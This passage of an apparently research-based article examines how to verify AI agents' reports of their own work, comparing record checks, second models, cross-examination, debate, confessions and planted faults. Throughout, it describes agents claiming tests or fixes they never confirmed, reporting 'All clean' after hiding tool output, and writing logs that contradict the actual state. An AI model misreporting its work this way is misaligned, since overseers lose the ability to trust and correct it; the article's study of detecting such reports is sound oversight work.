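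The researchers then split the work between two agents. Astra wrote the code, while Fable tested it without seeing the source and decided when to submit it. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all be correct was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote code alone in a single response. The separate tester may not explain the whole gain, because the models working alone could not run their code.

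Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, audited ten cases in which an agent announced that it had fixed a defect in an online platform's code. They could not confirm four of the fixes in the files the agent had named. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The researchers also run the agent they audited.

The details of the four cases suggest that the fixes may have existed. In two, the researchers found the relevant code in a different file. In another, it was in a file of the right name in a folder they had not searched. In the last, they found the code within the searched folders and could not explain their own negative verdict. The agent may have done the work and described its location wrongly, or the audit may have been at fault. The researchers did not run the code, so they cannot tell whether any of the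 ten fixes worked.

False reports on failed work need different precautions from those on successful work, because a failure may eventually reveal that the report was false, while a success will not. The published figures mostly describe failed or mixed work.

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | Outcome of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Successes that broke at least one of six requirements | 27% to 78% | Successful by the benchmark's standard |
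| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with an unfaithful claim | 37.24% of 435 | Mixed, with no separate figures |
| Yang and colleagues | Challenged claims that overstated success | 69.3% of 339 | Failed or incomplete |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the records contradict | 9 of 61 | Mixed, with no separate figures |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Submissions whose own tests had poor coverage | 73.1% of 249 | Failed |
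| Lei and Lei | Fixes not confirmed in the named file | 4 of 10 | Unknown |

It is still unknown how often a correct result comes with a false report of a check. Only Cao and colleagues' figure is limited to successful work, but it covers much more than false reports. The claims that users challenged in Yang and colleagues' study probably include too few cases of good work with a false report, because users tend to object when something breaks. Their to-do example is one such case, in which the agent created all four files and got only the total wrong. Hamdi and colleagues did not examine how many correct submissions had relied on equally weak tests.

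### How an unsupported claim gains standing

Suppose an agent writes in its notes that a library supports a retry option, although it never checked. Another agent takes over, reads the notes and tells the programmer that an earlier review confirmed the option. The programmer adds this to the project's documentation. Any agent that later checks the project's documentation can truthfully report finding the claim there, even though nobody has opened the library's documentation.

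*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls this kind of process semantic laundering. A claim with weak support passes through a trusted channel, and the system then treats it as well supported, although no step added an observation or an established rule of inference.

The paper's main example is an agent with a tool called a risk expert. When the agent calls the tool to assess a task, the tool passes the question to another language model, which replies that the risk is high. The surrounding software adds this reply to the agent's context as a tool result, in the same form as a reading from a database, and the agent then treats the other model's opinion as an observation. The same thing can happen when a second agent "validates" a claim by reading it and agreeing, and the system records the agreement as evidence.

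Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to Gettier's cases, but argue that in many agent systems the gap between justification and truth results from the design and not from chance. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The system treats statements from the agent and statements from its tools as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever sort of tool produced it.
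3. Statements written by a model can affect how confidently the system asserts other statements.

In their proof, Romanchuk and Bondar trace one claim through such a system. The agent's model writes the claim, a tool sends it to another model, and the system accepts the reply as an observation. The system then treats the original claim as better supported, using one model's statement as evidence for another's. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable in these systems and that better models cannot remove it.

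One proposed remedy is to label every tool by what it does. An observer, such as a database query, reads the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms existing observations. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the system should never count as observations.

The argument is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. The proof introduces a tool with a language model inside it, which the three assumptions do not require. A system whose tools only read databases could satisfy all three without circularity, and Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the second assumption causes trouble only when a system's tools include generators. The theorem shows that such systems have no safeguard against laundering, but not how often it happens, and the researchers ran no experiments to find out.

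They also give no weight to reliability. On their account, even a perfect model's opinion adds no support unless it comes with a new observation or an established rule. Yet FaithDetector is a language model that judges another model's statements, and Yang and colleagues measured how often it is right. If a detector with 91% precision flags a claim, that is a good reason to doubt the claim, as Goldman's reliabilism easily explains.

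The labels still help a reviewer trace a claim to its origin. A validating agent that opened the documentation added an observation, but agreement from agents that only read the first agent's report adds no support to the claim, however many of them agree.

### Comparing a report with the record

A record check compares what a model says it saw or did with an independent log. Suppose the library agent finishes a job with this report: "I checked the documentation for version 2, added the retry option to the download code, and all the tests pass." The software that runs the agent recorded these events:

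1. The agent opened the documentation for version 3.
2. It edited the download code.
3. It ran the 12 tests for the download code, and all passed.
4. It edited the download code again.
5. It sent the report.

The reviewer first splits the report into claims, because one sentence can mix true and false ones, and then looks for a logged event that matches each claim. If a complete log contains no matching event, the agent has reported something it did not do. If there is a match, the reviewer checks whether the event came after the last relevant change and whether it covers everything in the claim.

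| Claim | Matching event | After the last change? | Covers the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the documentation for version 2. | 1 | Does not apply | No, the page was for version 3 | Contradicted |
| It added the retry option. | 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes, if the edits contain the option | Supported |
| All the tests pass. | 3 | No, event 4 came later | No, it ran only the tests for the download code | Unsupported |

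The verdicts would be the same even if version 2 has the option and the final code passes every test, because a record check does not require the reviewer to know the right answer. Neither does Bronder's automatic rule for finding unsupported answers.

Checking the order of events exposes the AgentSWE builders that vouched for code they had changed since the last run. This check works only if the reviewer expects the events in the right order. Lei and Lei required a file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement of the fix. But an honest agent edits the file before announcing the fix, so their rule can reject an honest claim, and it can accept a false one if the file is edited later. Three of their ten claims failed this test, but that is little reason to doubt those three.

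Deciding whether a check covered what was claimed usually takes the most judgement. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin (an add-on to a larger program) by starting it with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the next attempt. The log did contain a test that passed after the last change, but that test had not used the real program. The agent should have reported that it used a stand-in and had not checked startup in the real program.

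Another agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but filtered out all the output except a line saying that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same line even when there are problems. A reviewer who asked only whether the agent had run the tool would have passed the report.

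### When the record is incomplete or misleading

A missing log entry proves that an agent skipped a check only if the log would have recorded that check. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 challenged claims unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work. Reviewers should mark such claims as undetermined. Treating every gap as a false report would lead them to accuse some agents unfairly, while accepting every claim that the log does not contradict would let agents report checks they never made whenever the log would not have recorded them.

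The agent may also have written the record. Wang and colleagues found this problem in several agents that the AgentSWE builders had modified. One reported that it had applied a change to a user's files exactly once, and its log had an entry marked "completed". But the test environment's record showed that it had applied nothing, and a required file was missing. In 13 of the 33 cases where a builder delivered a modified agent, that agent reported outcomes that contradicted its logs or the actual state. A reviewer should therefore use records that the agent can't write, or inspect the files directly.

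Even an independent and complete log can be misleading if a tool describes its results badly. The archive search discussed earlier returned 20 documents without showing that thousands more matched. The same study, *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes another tool in that archive, which searched for words within a document. When it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text", although it read at most the first million characters. One search term first appeared 72 characters after that limit. An agent could truthfully report that it had run the search, and the log would show the search, the right document and a message indicating that the full text was searched. The agent would still be wrong to conclude that the term was absent.

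The experiment measured the effect on reviewers by pairing false answers with two versions of the tool's output, one with the misleading wording and one that disclosed the limits. Three AI verifiers from different companies judged whether the output supported each answer. For three kinds of defect (overstated search coverage, hidden limits on results and estimates presented as exact), the verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the misleading wording and 0 times out of 90 with the clear wording. For a fourth kind, confusion between two sets of ID numbers, acceptance fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

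Three verifiers were no better than one in the first 90 judgements, because all three relied on the same misleading text. Another test used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading such text. The table shows how often verifiers accepted these answers, depending on the question and the evidence.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
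| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers a better question helped only once they also had the missing facts. Someone therefore has to compare the tool's text with what its code does. In the same study, a coding agent instructed to make that comparison found the archive's remaining known defects and twelve unlisted ones. The instructions drew on knowledge of the archive's defects, so finding the known ones was not a fair test. Better evidence comes from two widely used open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, where following the same instructions also uncovered misleading tool output. OpenClaw's developers have accepted a correction.

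## What each kind of review catches and misses

Suppose the library agent correctly says that the library retries failed downloads, but claims it checked the documentation and quotes a sentence it made up. Several common kinds of review will miss the made-up quote and approve the reply.

### Looking up the fact and asking a second model

Looking up the fact confirms the claim, because the claim is true. Asking a second model the same question usually confirms it too, but that model's answer depends on the library and its own knowledge, not on what the first agent did. If the second model is right 95% of the time, it will agree with a true claim 95% of the time, whether the first agent read the claim somewhere or invented it.

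Take the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, of which the agent made up 100, and suppose that the second model answers yes or no to each. On average, the result is:

| | Claims | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Made up but true | 90 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Made up and false | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The second model approves 86 of the 100 fabrications. Those 86 make up 9.1% of the approved claims, compared with 10% fabrications in the original batch, so agreement is almost no evidence that the agent did its work. Even a perfect lookup of every fact would leave that share at 9.1%. Disagreement isn't much better evidence of a fault, because 45 of the 59 disputed claims are supported.

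The example assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models were accurate overall, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. A second opinion from a closely related model is therefore a weaker check even on whether the claim is true.

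### Asking the agent how it knows

An agent that invented a sentence can also invent a page number for it, but it may still admit the gap if the reviewer asks a specific enough question.

In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs in which a tool had accepted a broad search but never returned the results. Each log ended with a question that couldn't be answered without the missing results. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. When it only had to answer the final question, it did not mention the gap for 73 of 100 logs. Adding "Be honest in your response." reduced this to 9.

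Rocchia also had the model attach a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In two runs, the model wrote in 71 and 70 of the 100 records that nothing was unresolved. Rocchia compared the records with the answers in the second run and found that whenever an answer left out the gap, its record did too. A programmer would therefore do better to ask "Did you open the documentation for version 2, and at which step?" than to give the agent a form with a space for doubts. The programmer should also ask about jobs with nothing missing, since a model that always said yes would have scored 110 out of 110 as well.

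Developers can also train models to admit faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report on whether its answer followed instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing in it counts against the answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage includes cases with no violation, so if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

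In almost all the cases where the model failed to confess, it was confused or had not detected its mistake. An agent that mistakes a memory for something it has just read would also fail to confess, because it would be unaware of the error.

### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, the reviewer looks for contradictions. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model question another about a claim and then decide whether it was true. In their example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. Under questioning, it named Hymenaeus instead, so the examiner rejected the claim. With the models of the time, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false.

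The method works because a false claim often conflicts with other things the model knows, but a made-up claim that happens to be true usually doesn't. If the examiner asks what the retry option is called and how many attempts it makes, an agent that remembers the library well will answer consistently and correctly. The examiner will accept the claim, and Cohen and colleagues would count this as a success because they scored only whether claims were true.

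*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains when questioning provides evidence. It adapts a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover. A reply counts as evidence only if the verifier can check it and the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the prover answers.

In one example, an organiser tests a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by comparing randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. Suppose 5% of the requirements in a long schedule conflict. Each check has a 5% chance of exposing a conflict, and 59 checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. An assurance that the model balanced the rooms carefully would add no evidence that the schedule is free of conflicts.

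Every extra check also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the organiser misreads one entry in a hundred and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, a perfect schedule will pass all 59 checks only 55% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues want people to be able to accept a claim without knowing how the model produced it, so a claim the agent made up should pass every check about the library if it happens to be true. To find out that the agent made it up, the reviewer has to ask what the agent did. "Which heading was the sentence under?" is a better question than "How carefully did you read the page?" because the programmer can check the answer against the page. But the agent may open the page only after being asked, so the programmer still needs the log of the original job.

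### Debate and independent critics

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

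In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. One critique helped about as much as a full exchange and took less computation.

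A judge in either experiment succeeds by accepting true statements or correct solutions. If two models debated whether the library can retry downloads, a good judge and an honest critic would both side with the agent.

Some versions of debate narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a formal version in which one model makes a series of claims, a second may challenge any of them, and the verifier settles only the challenged claim, with outside help. Such a debate could expose the library agent if the models argued about whether it had opened the documentation, because the judge could settle the dispute by checking one entry in the log.

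None of these experiments on cross-examination and debate reports separate results for correct answers with faulty reasoning, so they do not show how often either method exposes such reasoning. The few separate results come from reviewers working alone. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested 11 step-grading models on 521 mathematics solutions that had a correct answer but a wrong step. The average share of errors each model found ranged from 3.8% to 58.1%. These averages weight four problem sets equally, although one contains only 7 solutions. Across all 521 solutions, the best model found about 66% of the errors. Debate experiments could produce comparable figures by having the judge label every sentence of a solution as correct or flawed, as reviewers do in *FindTheFlaws* (2025).

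### Reading the reasoning, checking the log and changing the evidence

An answer-blind reviewer who sees only the library agent's written reasoning has little to object to. The agent wrote that it opened the page and found a sentence about retries, and its conclusion follows from that.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same difficulty in solutions to school mathematics problems. Only 32.9% of solutions with wrong answers contained a false equation that a program could locate. In one solution without a false equation, a model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem did not call for, but did all the arithmetic correctly. A program that checked each solution for internal faults flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, but 18.3% of the correct solutions. It could detect an error only if the error left a mark in the text, such as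 an unexplained number, and the agent's invented sentence leaves no such mark.

Reviewers do only slightly better when they can see the whole argument. Yeadon and colleagues tested blind reviewers on physics solutions with correct answers, and the reviewers averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.586, where guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues used human readers because automatic detection, though cheap, had limited success.

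Discarding answers on the basis of a weak review can throw out many sound ones. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26.28% of a model's correct mathematics answers had flawed reasoning. The researchers ranked the correct answers using a model that grades steps and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed answers, whereas discarding half at random would be expected to remove 50%. Out of every 1,000 correct answers, the ranking discarded about 173 flawed solutions and 327 sound ones.

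A record check exposes the library agent immediately, but it would miss an agent that opened the page and still answered from memory, or one that guessed without claiming to have looked.

An evidence test, such as removing the retry option from the agent's copy of the documentation, can catch all three. Bronder's automatic version needed only one extra lookup for each answer it flagged.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

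When a reviewer reports no faults, either there are none or the reviewer missed them. To find out which, someone can plant known faults in the material and count how many the reviewer catches.

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method for software in the early 1970s, and programmers call it error seeding. Suppose testers find s of S planted errors, along with n natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated total number of natural errors is

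N = n × S/s

For example, a reviewer compares 400 agent reports with their logs, and 40 of the reports contain a planted fault. The reviewer finds 30 of the planted faults and 18 natural ones. The catch rate is 30/40, or 75%, so there are about 18/0.75 = 24 natural faults, and the reviewer has missed about 6. This estimate is rough because there are only 40 planted faults. The true catch rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%, which would put the number of natural faults between 21 and 30.

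To measure how well a reviewer catches accidentally correct claims, a tester must plant faults that leave the answers correct. For example, the tester can choose a job in which the agent opened the documentation, then delete that call from the reviewer's copy of the log. The answer is still right, but the log no longer supports the report. The test also needs plenty of unaltered jobs to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch all 40 planted faults.

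Mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, applies the same idea to software tests. A tool makes small changes to a program and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make a test fail. For example, changing x × x to x + x turns a program that squares a number into the doubling program discussed earlier. A test with the input 2 misses this mutant.

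Some mutants, such as one that computes (−x) × (−x), behave exactly like the original. No test can catch them, so testers have to leave them out of the score. The same problem arises in reviews of reasoning. If a planted change, such as putting valid steps in a different order, isn't a fault, a reviewer who passes it hasn't missed anything.

The estimate also depends on planted faults being as hard to find as natural ones. Cohen and colleagues had models write false claims to test their examiner, and one claim placed Fontenay in Antarctica. A reviewer who catches that might still miss a claim that puts Fontenay in the wrong part of France. If the reviewer in the example catches natural faults only half as often as planted ones, there are 48 natural faults instead of 24, and the reviewer has missed 30 instead of 6.

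Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared real faults in a program with faults planted by hand, and found that the planted ones seemed harder for tests to detect. Copying faults that reviewers have already found in real jobs is a sensible precaution, although it leaves out any kind of fault that reviewers always miss.

### Records that fit too well

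A reviewer can sometimes find a fault in a record without an independent log, because real measurements vary by chance. The best-known example is Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments, published in 1866, from which he worked out basic laws of inheritance. Around 1900, other botanists obtained similar ratios, which confirmed the laws. Their agreement, like a second model's, did not show whether Mendel had reported his own counts accurately.

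The statistician Ronald Fisher examined those counts in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936). He used the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a set of counts is from a prediction:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)²/expected

In one experiment, Mendel counted 5,474 round peas and 1,850 wrinkled ones. His theory predicts a ratio of 3 to 1, or 5,493 and 1,831. Both counts are off by 19, so χ² is 361/5,493 + 361/1,831, or 0.26. χ² averages 1 in such comparisons, and chance alone gives 0.26 or less about 39% of the time, so this result is unremarkable.

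Fisher added up the equivalent of 84 independent comparisons between Mendel's counts and the counts his laws predict. If the laws were right and Mendel had reported ordinary counts, the total, called χ², should have been about 84 and would rarely have fallen below 58. It was 41.6, and the chance of a total that low is about 7 in 100,000. Scientists usually doubt a theory when χ² is too large. Here the laws were right, but χ² was too small because the data fitted them too closely.

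Fisher also found that some of Mendel's counts matched a slightly wrong prediction. To tell pure plants from hybrids, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as pure if none of them showed the recessive trait (the one that hybrids carry but do not display). A hybrid has a (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of passing as pure. About a third of the 600 plants he tested should have been pure, so with the misclassified hybrids included, he should have counted about 222 as pure. He reported 201, close to the 200 expected by someone who had overlooked the misclassified hybrids. This gap alone could be chance, but it points in the same direction as the total.

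Fisher concluded that someone had adjusted most of the data, and suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have done it. A. W. F. Edwards reanalysed the counts in 1986 and agreed that they were too close to the predictions. Other researchers have proposed less damning explanations. Mendel may have classified doubtful peas in the direction he expected, or stopped counting when a ratio looked right. Pires and Branco (2010) showed that the pattern would also arise if he had repeated some experiments that came out badly and reported only the better result. Some defenders add that he may have grown more than ten offspring per plant, which would have reduced the number of misclassified hybrids. Hartl and Fairbanks (2007) found no convincing evidence of deliberate falsification.

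The test therefore gives good reason to think that Mendel's published counts are not a complete and unbiased record of what he saw, but it can't show who changed or selected them, or whether anyone meant to deceive.

The same test works on an agent that reports many measurements. Suppose an agent claims to have run 20 trials of 100 downloads each on a simulated network where every download has a 50% chance of failing, and reports 49, 50 or 51 failures in every trial. The chance of landing in that range is 24% for one trial and about 3 in 10 trillion for all 20. A reviewer could reject this record without knowing whether the downloading code works. The test can't detect a single invented sentence about a documentation page, because that sentence contains no random variation.

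### Proofs that a computer checks

Reviewers don't need to know how a model reached its answer when the answer contains its whole justification and a program can check all of it, as with a proof in the formal language Lean. A model that found such a proof by luck, from memory or through a mistaken analogy has still proved the theorem.

Someone must still check that the formal theorem matches the original informal claim, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, it may not. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but the formal version also allows zero. The model can then validly prove that a solution exists by giving 0³ + 1³ = 1³, although the equation has no solution in positive whole numbers. The formal theorem's assumptions may also contradict one another, which would let a model validly prove anything from them.

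A reviewer can try the formal statement on small cases, confirm that all its assumptions can hold at once, and have Lean list the axioms (basic assumptions) that the proof uses. This requires understanding the original question, but is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

The proof also establishes only the theorem. If the model adds that it searched the literature and found no earlier proof, the reviewer needs to check the record to verify that claim.

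Some ordinary claims come close to this ideal. The programmer can install version 2 of the library, interrupt a download and see whether the library tries again. A retry would show that the library can retry after that kind of failure, however the agent arrived at its answer, but not that it retries after every kind.

### Choosing a review

The table compares the reviews, including their false alarms.

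| Review | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | Cost and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the fact | A trustworthy source | False claims | Every true invention | Repeats the agent's work. False alarms are rare if the source is current. |
| Second model | A model that makes different mistakes | Most false claims | Nearly every true invention | Cheap. In the example above, 45 of 59 disputed claims were supported. |
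| Asking the agent | A specific question and a log to check the reply | Faults that the agent recognises and admits | Faults it has not noticed, and invented replies | Very cheap. Rocchia's judge found no false alarms in 400 answers about complete logs. |
| Cross-examination or debate | Replies that the judge can check | False claims, especially those that conflict with other replies | True inventions that fit with everything else | Several model calls. Up to a fifth of the claims that Cohen and colleagues' examiner rejected were true. |
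| Answer-blind review | Written steps | Invalid steps | Invented observations that fit the argument | Expert time or a capable model. Blind reviewers flagged about 35% of sound physics solutions. |
| Record check | A complete log that the agent cannot alter | Reports of actions that never happened | Pages opened but ignored, and guesses presented as guesses | Cheap for simple claims. An incomplete log can make an honest report look false. |
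| Evidence test | Knowledge of which fact decides the answer | Answers that do not depend on the evidence | Faults that the altered evidence does not touch | At least one more run. Good memory or random variation can look like a fault. |
| Statistical review | Many measurements with a known amount of random variation | Invented or selected data | Single claims, and inventions with realistic variation | Simple arithmetic. A wrong assumption about the variation can raise a false alarm. |
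| Computer-checked proof | A formal statement and proof | Every invalid step | A theorem that is not the intended one | Translation into a formal language. The program rejects sound arguments that leave out steps. |

Whether to review the process at all depends on what will happen to later answers. Let n be the number of later claims that people will accept unchecked, f the share that the agent makes up, and t the share of those inventions that will be true. Let L be the loss from relying on a false claim, d the chance that the review exposes the fault, and C the cost of the review. If exposing the fault lets the programmer stop it, a review is worth its cost when

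d × n × f × (1 − t) × L > C

Suppose the programmer will rely on 1,000 more claims, a false one costs $20 to fix, and the agent makes up 10% of its claims. Tracing 20 claims to their origin costs $300 and, as calculated earlier, has an 88% chance of exposing the fault. If 90% of the made-up claims are true, as with famous libraries, the agent will make 10 false claims, which will cost $200 to fix. The review would save $176 on average, less than it costs. If the programmer moves to obscure libraries and only half of the made-up claims are true, there will be 50 false claims, and the same review would save $880 on average.

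The formula gives a rule based on three conditions:

- **Full checks:** If someone will fully check every later answer, n is zero, so a process review prevents no losses. Checking the answers is enough.
- **Stakes:** If people will rely on unchecked answers, the case for reviewing the process grows with L. At $5,000 per false claim, the review in the example would be worth its cost even for famous libraries.
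- **Changing conditions:** If the questions, sources or software will change, the programmer can't assume that t will stay the same. An error rate measured on the old questions is then a poor guide, and reviewing the process is worth more.

When a process review is worth the effort and the agent reports actions, a record check is usually the best place to start because the log already exists. If the log shows that the agent opened the right page, or if the agent made no claim about its actions, an evidence test can show whether the answer depended on that page. Answer-blind review is better suited to derivations, where the argument is written out. If people will rely on any of these reviews for long, they should occasionally plant faults to measure how many the reviewers miss.
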